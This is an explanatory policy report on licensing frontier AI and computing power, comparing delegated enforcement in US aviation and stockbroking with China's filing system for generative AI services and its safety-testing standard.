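# Licensing advanced AI and computing power: how companies and governments could share enforcement

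## What an AI licence is and who can enforce it

An AI licence is permission that a company must get from an authority before it trains, releases or runs certain AI systems, or operates the computing power behind them. The authority can refuse, suspend or revoke the licence. Governments already license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks in this way. Licensing AI gained support in 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended it to a US Senate committee and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent licensing body. Most proposals target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. Formal US federal policy has since moved away from mandatory licensing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and, according to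 a 2026 paper from the Hoover Institution, ruled out interpreting the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

AI companies hold most of the information and technical skill needed to enforce a licence, but only governments can compel compliance and punish violations. Many proposals therefore divide enforcement between them.

### Licensing, registration, disclosure, audit and liability

Writers on AI policy often use "licensing" and "registration" interchangeably. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by what the official does. Under registration, a company files information so that the government knows who is doing what. Under licensing, an official reviews the application and decides whether the activity may start. A lobbyist for a foreign government must register with the US Department of Justice within ten days of taking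 on the client, but nobody at the department judges whether the work should go ahead. A vaccine maker must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its studies, wait for the agency's review and sometimes admit inspectors to its factory.

A scheme's official name is a poor guide to whether it is a licensing scheme. Pesticides need "registration" under US law, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before approving it, so the registration is effectively a licence.

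Disclosure requires less of the authority. A company publishes information about its systems or practices, and customers, journalists and investors interpret it for themselves. In an audit, an examiner checks a company's records or products against a stated standard. A licensing authority may consider the findings, but they do not by themselves permit the company to do anything. Under liability, a court orders whoever caused harm to pay for it, whether or not any official understood the risk beforehand. These tools are easy to combine. For example, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have made registration, testing before release, incident reports and audits conditions of holding a licence.

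### Four things to license

A government could require a licence to operate large amounts of compute (the chips and computing power used to train or run AI), to train a model, to release it, or to use it for a particular purpose. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) shows how three of these would fit together. In the paper's example, Microsoft would need a licence to host frontier training in its data centres. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in a licensed data centre and another to offer the finished model to customers. Each licence would have its own conditions, such as physical and network security for the data centre and safety testing for the model.

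Licensing by use already exists. The FDA approved its first medical device with machine learning in 1995 and had approved 950 AI devices by August 2024. It can do this because each device has a stated purpose that an examiner can test it against. Guha and colleagues doubt that the method carries over to general-purpose models, because nobody knows all of a model's uses when its developer finishes training it. Updates are another difficulty. The FDA has begun to let manufacturers agree in advance on a range of permitted changes, but a licence for a frontier model would need some rule about how large an update must be before the developer has to apply again.

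Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early case for licensing at more than one stage in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They note that a licence lets an authority prevent a breach rather than penalise it afterwards with fines and orders. A licence to release a model would resemble drug approval, in that the developer would have to show that it had met the safety standards before selling the model. They argue that licensing only at release may come too late for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before release, and employees can leak it. Developers also use models internally and test them on paid workers before release, which blurs the line between development and release. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer uses them to produce inventions and sells those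 instead. An authority that oversees training also learns what is coming and can adapt its rules sooner.

A development licence might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues offer two precedents. US rules require a special certificate for test flights of experimental aircraft, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. Neither comparison is exact, but both answer the objection that research should need no permission until there is a product.

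The theft argument seems the strongest of these. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to a model called LLaMa, and within a week users had posted its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) on several websites. Revoking a release licence would not have recovered the weights, and the same is true of any open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. However, the proposal said that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, and it reserved licensing for activities where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate.

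Lawmakers can also license the company instead of the activity, much as a state licenses doctors rather than individual operations. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed this for dominant platforms, which it identified by users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a test of market size would have missed it.

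### Five tasks of enforcement

Under any licence, somebody has to set the standards, monitor whether companies meet them, report what happens, decide on applications and punish violations. A law can give these tasks to different bodies.

Companies have most to offer in setting standards. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators lack expertise and information. On those assumptions, a regulator will be better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They recommend that governments first mandate broad principles, supervise closely how companies apply them, and move towards specific rules as officials learn. However, broad principles cost more to enforce and leave a company more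 room to argue that it has complied. Established firms also gain from standards that they already meet and newcomers cannot afford to meet. Governments can involve other interested groups and make standards binding, but they can be slow. US agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published standards in 1986 and 1993, but not all visa posts and airports were taking ten prints until 2008.

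A developer's own staff are best placed to monitor its work because they know which chips are running, on what data, and how the model performs in tests. A compute provider, which rents out chips, sees some of this from outside. Inspectors see it only if the law lets them enter buildings and demand records. Private auditors can check what providers and inspectors can't see, but the company under audit usually chooses and pays them.

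Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured the effects of that arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor every year. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, but some still sold reports for less than it cost to take the readings. The researchers enrolled all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half of them to a different system. Those plants had to accept a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid from a central pool. An independent agency made unannounced repeat measurements, with a 20% chance of checking any given reading. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

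Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants, whose operators had the most to fear from the regulator. The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them had the largest effect. AI models are also harder to test than effluent. A technician can sample the same pipe again two weeks later, but drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities depends heavily on the tester's skill, and two honest testers may disagree. Still, the finding is directly relevant to any scheme in which AI developers would pick their own inspectors.

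The conflict of interest in reporting is simpler: the developer learns of an accident first and may lose its licence by telling the authority. Governments can make it an offence not to report accidents and protect employees who come forward, but they then have to guard the secrets they collect, which rivals and foreign states would like to steal. Government agencies don't always report candidly either. A 2020 executive order told US agencies to publish inventories of their own AI uses. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI.

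A company can decide within hours to hold back a model, but it gives up revenue, and a less careful competitor may take its customers. A public authority has no sales to lose, and its refusal binds every company. But it tends to lack expert staff. Smith observes that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in industry and academia, and he regards speed as the most important attribute of an AI regulator. The FDA's record suggests that speed is hard to achieve. Its median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, and researchers suspect that it had become faster partly by accepting less evidence. Officials who depend on industry for knowledge may also come to see matters as industry does, a problem known as regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating officials between posts regularly and requiring them to wait before working for companies they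 regulated.

Governments also have an interest in the decision, because they want their country's developers to lead. According to the Hoover Institution paper, the US president withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 order, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

Companies can share less in punishment than in any other enforcement task. A compute provider can cut off a customer, and an industry body can expel a member, but each loses income and the offender can go elsewhere. Only the state can impose fines, closures and prison terms, and it may also be reluctant to punish. US law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to post results in a federal database, and those who don't can be fined thousands of dollars a day. A study that Guha and colleagues cite found almost 55% of a sample of trials in violation, and officials had avoided punishing anyone.

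### When penalties deter

Economists usually express deterrence as an inequality. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > g

where p is the probability that it will have to pay the penalty, F is the size of the penalty and g is what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by releasing a model without a licence, and the fine is $1 billion. If the authority catches and fines one offender in ten, the expected penalty is $100 million and the violation pays. To deter it, the authority must catch more than one in five, or lawmakers must raise the fine above $2 billion. The clinical trials show why p has to be the probability of punishment and not merely of discovery. Anyone could look up the missing results, but with no fines in prospect p was close to zero.

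Raising the fine, F, deters an offender more only until F reaches the most it can pay. If the developer could pay at most $300 million, even by selling everything it owns, a $2 billion fine deters it no more than a $300 million fine. The authority then has to catch more than two offenders in three to deter the violation.

The same ceiling weakens liability for accidents. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed parties who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. If the unlicensed release has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, the expected harm is $500 million. But the developer can lose no more than $300 million, so its expected liability is only $3 million. It has no financial reason to spend $20 million on tests that would remove the danger, even though their benefit to everyone else would be 25 times their cost. It also has less reason to insure, since part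 of the premium would cover damages it would never have paid. Shavell (2005) adds that people with too few assets not only take too little care but also take part in risky activities too often, and examines a requirement to hold minimum assets or insurance as a remedy.

This leads to an argument for regulating in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The second and third favour regulating frontier AI, because the possible harm may exceed the assets of even a large company and victims may struggle to trace it to one model. The first favours liability, since developers know far more than officials. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*,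 Shavell (1983) concluded that the two generally work best together, because each is imperfect for a different reason.

Under a licensing system, it matters less whether a developer can pay for the damage it causes, because the authority can act before any damage occurs. The authority can also threaten to take away the developer's right to operate. But it still has to find developers that never apply for a licence, and they have no licence to lose.

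### Compute thresholds

A licensing law needs a threshold that companies can check for themselves before they start training. Many proposals use training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in California's law on frontier developers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute suits this purpose. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can deny someone chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Compute is easy to measure. A few companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

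Reaching a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes roughly 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A realistic rate for an H100, which went on sale in 2022, is 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, so one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to do the work, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, the run needs about 45 megawatts, as much as 35,000 to 40,000 average American homes use. A threshold ten times higher would take ten times as many chips and ten times the power for the same 90 days.

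| Training compute | Length of run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 180 days | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 year | 800 | 1.1 MW |

A run at the higher threshold requires industrial-scale resources, but a developer willing to wait could reach the lower one with 800 chips and the electricity supply of a modest commercial site. Each new generation of chips does more work per second, so fewer are needed to reach a given threshold.

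Compute remains a loose proxy for what a model can do, because better algorithms and data produce the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, developers could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP in a little over three years, and so with a tenth of the chips. Lawmakers could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then cover many more models, most of them harmless, and Guha and colleagues warn that the volume could overwhelm a licensing office.

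Developers can also improve a model after training by tuning it further, connecting it to other software, or training it on a stronger model's answers. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University tuned LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600. Later work found that models tuned this way did not match the larger model. But the Stanford team paid nothing for LLaMA's original training, and under a law that counted only the team's own compute, the total would have been close to zero.

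Some dangerous systems need very little computation. A drug-discovery model running on a company's own server produced 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. It would fall far below any computing threshold set for frontier models, and Sastry and colleagues accept that such small-scale systems need other controls.

Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to design around it. When the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance, Nvidia built slower chips that fell just below the limit. Anderljung and colleagues therefore treat compute as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and expect regulators to refine the definition as they learn which training runs produce dangerous capabilities.

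## Aviation and stockbroking: private bodies that enforce federal rules

A government that lacks the staff to run a licensing system can give part of the work to a private body, which inspects, certifies or disciplines companies on the government's authority and under its supervision. The United States has used this arrangement, called delegated enforcement, for decades with aircraft makers and stockbrokers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has called for aviation-style regulation of AI and for licensed private verifiers.

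Supporters of delegation value the expertise of people who work in the industry. They also expect a private body to hire and act faster than a government agency, and to pay for itself out of industry fees. Critics worry most about regulatory capture, which can happen without bribery because examiners hear the firm's complaints far more often than anyone else's. The people who would suffer from a bad decision are scattered and seldom hear of it until afterwards. A private examiner may also depend on the firm for a salary or a contract. An agency that stops doing technical work also tends to lose the engineers who could judge whether others are doing it well.

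### How aircraft makers certify their own designs

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. A federal statute, summarised in the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, lets the agency delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons. Under a 2005 regulation, whole companies can take on this work through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

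A manufacturer applies to the FAA office responsible for it. According to the FAA's *Become an ODA*, it must nominate an administrator and list the people who would do the checking, with each person's experience, proposed functions and limits. It also submits a draft procedures manual. If the FAA agrees, it issues a letter of designation, and the company sets up a separate unit to do the delegated work. Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, a law firm's guide, describes the unit as in effect the FAA's agent. The company pays the unit's members, but they answer to the FAA when acting on its behalf.

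On paper, the company's employees do the checking and the FAA keeps the most important decisions. For a new design, the unit compiles data on whether the aircraft meets the FAA's standards. FAA staff review the data, assess the unit's work and issue the type certificate only if they agree with its conclusions. Once production begins, a unit at the factory can decide by itself that a finished product matches the approved design and is safe to operate, but it cannot grant the original permission to manufacture.

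### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people and leading to a 20-month grounding, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported. Design flaws in the flight-control software, MCAS, helped cause the crashes. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots, and the FAA had missed the flaws when it certified the aircraft.

The Transportation Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, published an audit of that failure in February 2021, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. However, limitations in the agency's guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. World of Aviation adds that FAA officials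 did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The FAA could have refused the certificate at any point, but its staff did not know they had a reason to.

The auditors criticised the resources of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, which had just 47 employees, and raised concerns about undue pressure within Boeing's ODA unit. These problems need different remedies. An office of 47 would have relied on Boeing's analysis even if no Boeing employee had held delegated authority, so ending delegation without hiring engineers would have achieved little. The pressure, however, results directly from having employees certify their employer's product. Boeing engineers in the unit depend on the company for their careers, whereas the auditors in Gujarat whom Duflo and colleagues studied depended on each plant for only one contract.

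Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Since January 2022, the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* has required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer newly selects for an organization designation authorization (ODA) unit that works on aircraft design. An adjoining section targets interference with the members' duties. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its unit, but the FAA can now turn down a candidate who lacks the necessary skill or independence. The Code also requires the FAA to audit ODA units periodically. The agency set up an ODA office in 2019 to make supervision more consistent, and in April 2021 it moved the office directly under its head of aviation safety.

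The FAA still relied on company staff despite these changes. Even after the first reforms, the Department of Transportation OIG thought it unclear whether the agency could spot future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations. A later audit of 737 and 787 production again found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

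Delegation has grown. NBAA (2025), a business-aviation association, reported that a revised FAA order lets authorised companies take on some certification of pilots and other aviation staff. According to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), the FAA also plans to rely more on organisations and less on individual designees, because it finds organisations more efficient to manage. This is a sensible way to save officials' time, but it makes the work harder to take back, because the agency would first have to rebuild the staff to do it.

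### FINRA: a private regulator that can close a firm

In stockbroking, the private body also writes rules and punishes people who break them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a not-for-profit organisation that supervises broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. Federal law requires nearly all of them to join, so expulsion from FINRA amounts to expulsion from the industry, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) points out.

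The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA. FINRA drafts rules for its members, and the SEC can add to, change or delete them. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), which compares FINRA with a newer regulator for horseracing, the SEC can also enforce the rules itself, remove FINRA's directors or cancel its registration.

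FINRA's staff examine member firms and use software to screen trading across the markets. In 2024 the software processed an average of 716 billion market events a day, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. Staff also reviewed 75,125 advertisements and sales messages, received 11,908 complaints from investors, and referred 1,369 cases of suspected market abuse to the SEC and other authorities. A firm accused of a violation can settle the charge or contest it before FINRA's own hearing officers. It can appeal to the SEC, and from there to a federal court.

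| FINRA enforcement | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Restitution to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

These totals include minor violations and cases that FINRA handles for stock exchanges. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports a narrower count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024. But fines, restitution and surrendered profits rose over the same period from $87 million to $154 million.

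FINRA expels few firms but bars many individuals. *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in June 2026 FINRA expelled Reid & Rudiger, a New York broker-dealer with nine brokers, for churning, which means trading excessively in customers' accounts to earn commissions. Executives of small firms have long complained that FINRA picks on businesses without the resources to fight back, as InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports. If they are right, this is a mild form of capture, in which large members escape the scrutiny that small ones get. But FINRA's totals are not broken down by firm size, and small firms may commit more of the offences that lead to expulsion.

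FINRA's examiners are less exposed to pressure than Boeing's unit members, because the whole industry funds their employer and no single firm can dismiss them. But FINRA keeps the fines it collects, which gives it a reason to impose more. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* describes the safeguards. FINRA budgets for no income from fines, does not tie staff pay to them, and lets its board spend the money only on listed purposes such as new technology, training and rebuilding reserves. These rules weaken the incentive but do not remove it, since fines still covered $74.2 million of the $84.9 million that FINRA spent on eligible projects in 2025, including better tools for its own examiners.

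The system can be slow. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalise Frank Black, who ran a small securities firm in North Carolina, and the sanctions came to a little over $70,000. The SEC then took four years to decide his appeal, and the two bodies spent two more on a partial rehearing and a second appeal. *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) gives this account, and its publisher, the New Civil Liberties Alliance, wants the courts to end FINRA's enforcement powers. Even so, Black spent at least four of the ten years waiting for the SEC, the public supervisor. Closer supervision, which the Alliance also demands, would lengthen the wait unless the SEC had many more staff.

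### The constitutional objection to private enforcers

FINRA maintains that it is not part of the government, so most constitutional limits on government do not bind it when it investigates and punishes. Its opponents reply that, if so, it should not hold government powers. They rely on the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving governmental authority to a private body unless an accountable agency keeps the final power to approve, reject or modify what that body does.

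Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel, used this argument in a lawsuit. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Notice & Comment, a law blog, explains that the judges treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because an expelled firm has to close its securities business at once, and a later victory before the SEC cannot bring the business back. The court found only that Alpine was likely to win on this point, and it did not decide a separate claim about how the Constitution requires federal officers to be appointed.

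In June 2025, the Supreme Court considered a weaker form of delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telecommunications companies pay into a federal fund for universal service, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private company to help run it. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and took only non-binding advice from the company, according to SCOTUSblog's page on a companion case, *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers’ Research*.

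Private bodies may therefore advise the government, but they probably may not impose punishments that nobody can undo. Most enforcement falls between the two, and the appeals courts disagree about whether it is lawful. The test case is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress created in 2020 to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). After a court struck down the original law, Congress gave the FTC the same power over the Authority's rules that the SEC has over FINRA's, and three appeals courts have since accepted the part of the law that covers rule-making.

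Two federal appeals courts disagree over the Authority's powers to investigate, search, subpoena and fine. The Sixth Circuit upheld these powers in December 2025 because the FTC has "the final say" over the main provisions (quoted in BloodHorse, *Sixth Circuit Again Holds HISA Constitutional*). It reasoned that the FTC can rewrite the rules to control how the Authority enforces them. The Fifth Circuit ruled the opposite way in June 2026, saying that reviewing a penalty afterwards does not amount to supervising the investigation that led to it. It said FINRA is different because the SEC can enforce the rules itself, remove FINRA's directors and deregister it, while the FTC has none of these powers over the Authority.

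The Fifth Circuit has suspended its ruling while the dispute continues. Oklahoma and other states have asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The federal government's August 2026 response, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), describes the Authority as proposing rules and assisting the FTC. Under that description, the Authority's role is close to that of the adviser in *Consumers' Research*.

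In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit upheld FINRA's power over a brokerage's founder who had never registered with it, but questioned whether people in his position should have a jury trial, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). In October a broker penalised by FINRA asked the Supreme Court to hear a case against FINRA's in-house fines, according to Corso's *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (2026). The jury argument may now be weaker, because the Supreme Court held in 2026 that the FCC's financial penalties do not violate the right to a jury. But the FCC is a public agency, and a private body would still have to answer the nondelegation objection.

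Another June 2026 decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, affects the supervisors. The Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* (2026) interprets the ruling as extending to other commissions that exercise executive power, with a possible exception for the Federal Reserve. Putting a private AI regulator under an agency would make it easier to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but it would also expose the regulator to more influence from a president who may want the country's developers to move faster.

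### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI regulator modelled on FINRA could investigate developers and recommend penalties with little legal risk. Revoking a developer's licence would be riskier because, as with the expulsion in Alpine's case, the developer might have to stop work before any official had reviewed the decision. Lawmakers could require an official to approve each revocation first, but unless the agency kept qualified staff on call, this would sacrifice some of the speed that makes a private body attractive. A temporary order to delay a release would probably be easier to defend, since a court or agency could lift it, although months of delay could still do lasting damage to a company in a fast-moving market.

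Expulsion by FINRA is an effective penalty because brokers need access to markets that are closed to outsiders. An AI developer with its own chips can train a model without anybody's permission, so expulsion would matter only if chip suppliers, data centres or customers refused to deal with unlicensed developers. FINRA also sees a daily record of trading without having to ask each firm to describe its trades, but no regulator has an equivalent record of training runs.

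FINRA also supervises thousands of firms, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Few people outside Reid & Rudiger would have noticed if the firm had closed, but closing a frontier developer would disrupt millions of users and set back a national industry. In this respect frontier AI looks more like the market for large airliners, where the regulator cannot easily do without the company it oversees. A private AI regulator would draw most of its money and expertise from the same few developers, so it would be less protected than FINRA against pressure from any single member.

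Companies could also sue over how a regulator's costs are divided among them. The horseracing Authority at first charged fees weighted by prize money, and Churchill Downs, the racecourse company, sued after receiving a bill for about $2 million. A federal judge threw out the formula as arbitrary in April 2026. A levy on AI developers based on revenue or compute would invite similar lawsuits from whichever company paid the most.

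FINRA's fines are too small to serve as a model. In 2024, fines and surrendered profits averaged roughly $100,000 per new disciplinary action, which would not deter a developer that stood to gain hundreds of millions from an early release. Restitution works for brokers' customers, who have usually lost a sum that can be calculated and repaid, but it would do little for the victims of a large AI accident.

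Aviation is the closer parallel on safety, but an aircraft inspector has a written standard and an approved design to check against. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and they change their models often. The 737 MAX shows that one change can cause serious trouble even in a mature system. It updated an aircraft that the FAA first certified in the 1960s, and the danger came from new software whose importance the agency's staff did not grasp. Regulators could ground every 737 MAX while Boeing corrected the design, but nobody can withdraw every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

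## China: government filing with checks by app stores and platforms

In China, a company must complete a government procedure before it offers a chatbot or image generator to the public, and app stores check that it has done so. This system is much like the one that keeps brokers expelled by FINRA out of the securities markets.

The procedure that Chinese law calls "filing" works much like a licence to operate a service, because officials can withhold it. The name is misleading, as "registration" is for pesticides in the United States. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau describes filing as a condition of entering the market, not as proof of safety, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026).

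### What the company tests and what officials review

Seven Chinese central government agencies jointly issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Under them, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That phrase could cover almost any service that interacts with the public. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a consultancy's guide for foreign companies, lists translation tools, coding assistants and customer-service bots among the products that may have to be filed.

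*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from February 2024, called for providers to assess their own services first and submit the report when they filed. The provider applies through its local cyberspace office, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, completes the filing. Officials can check the report because the measures require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help.

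The measures set no deadline for a decision, list no grounds for refusal and offer no appeal. In practice, regulators refuse by withholding approval until a model satisfies them, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). If a company breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn it, criticise it publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The CAC can have other agencies block access to services based abroad.

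### The tests in the current standard

A national standard based on the 2024 document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", has eight types, which include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image as well as terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine types concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven harm to other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

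The company builds its own banks of test questions, updates them at least monthly and draws random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

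Because of the third test, a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The test's questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a general-purpose model has to discuss them acceptably.

The company must also check its training data. It may not use a source if more than 5% of the material sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and 96% of those items must be clean. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and update it every week.

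These pass marks are averages, so they can hide a serious weakness. The standard requires only 50 questions on terrorism and extremism in the 2,000-question bank. A model that answered all 50 badly and everything else well would score about 97.5%. The bank of questions the model should refuse needs only 20 on the same subject, or 4% of the minimum, so the model could answer all 20 and usually still pass. Because the company writes the questions, it can also make them easy. An official who tests the model with different questions could catch both problems, but regulators tend to lack the expert staff to do this.

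Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to write the standard, together with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after every "important" change to a model, but it does not define "important". The editors of the English translation doubt that officials can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

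Police inspections in 2026 give some grounds for that doubt. ITHome reports that the police inspected providers of models and services that had already filed or registered, and found problems with the sources, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies. One leading developer had outsourced its data labelling and knew nothing about the workers' training or qualifications, although the standard requires providers to train and assess them. The police did not say how serious most of the problems were, but a company's report to the regulator was evidently not a reliable indication of what it did afterwards.

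### A lighter route for companies that build on an approved model

A company that adds a filed model to its own product registers with the local cyberspace office and receives an "online number", rather than repeating the whole procedure. According to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), registration normally skips the review of the underlying model's training and data. The company remains responsible for its own content moderation, privacy and labelling. Registered products include a hospital's wellbeing app, the ride-hailing company Didi's customer-service bot and an assistant for Beijing's citizen hotline.

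By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Cumulative total in 2026 | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 988 | 598 |
| End of August | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 955 |

The August figures come from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), which notes that the totals are not counts of models or companies. Registrations rose by 60% in four months and filings by 26%. Local offices handle the registrations, so most of this growth did not add to the national regulator's work. A licensing authority worried about receiving too many small applications could also have local offices handle them.

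Whether a company needs a full filing or only a registration depends on who runs the model, not on the company's size. Sabio explains that a company needs a full filing if it has developed, fine-tuned or independently deployed a model. A start-up that serves customers from its own copy of an open-weight model therefore needs a full filing, while a large insurer that sends its customers' questions to Alibaba's filed model only needs to register. This steers small companies towards a few large providers, which officials can supervise more easily. It also gives those providers a commercial advantage.

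Many companies skip even the lighter step of registration. The police found that many businesses thought the model developer's filing covered them too, but anyone offering a service to the public must register it separately.

### How app stores and platforms enforce the rules

An app that uses a filed or registered model must show the model's name and its filing or online number, prominently in the app or on its product page. An app store can check the number against the government's list without any knowledge of AI. This is an easy way to find companies that never applied, which are a problem for any licensing authority. But a store that checks only the number would miss an app that displays one model's number and runs a different model.

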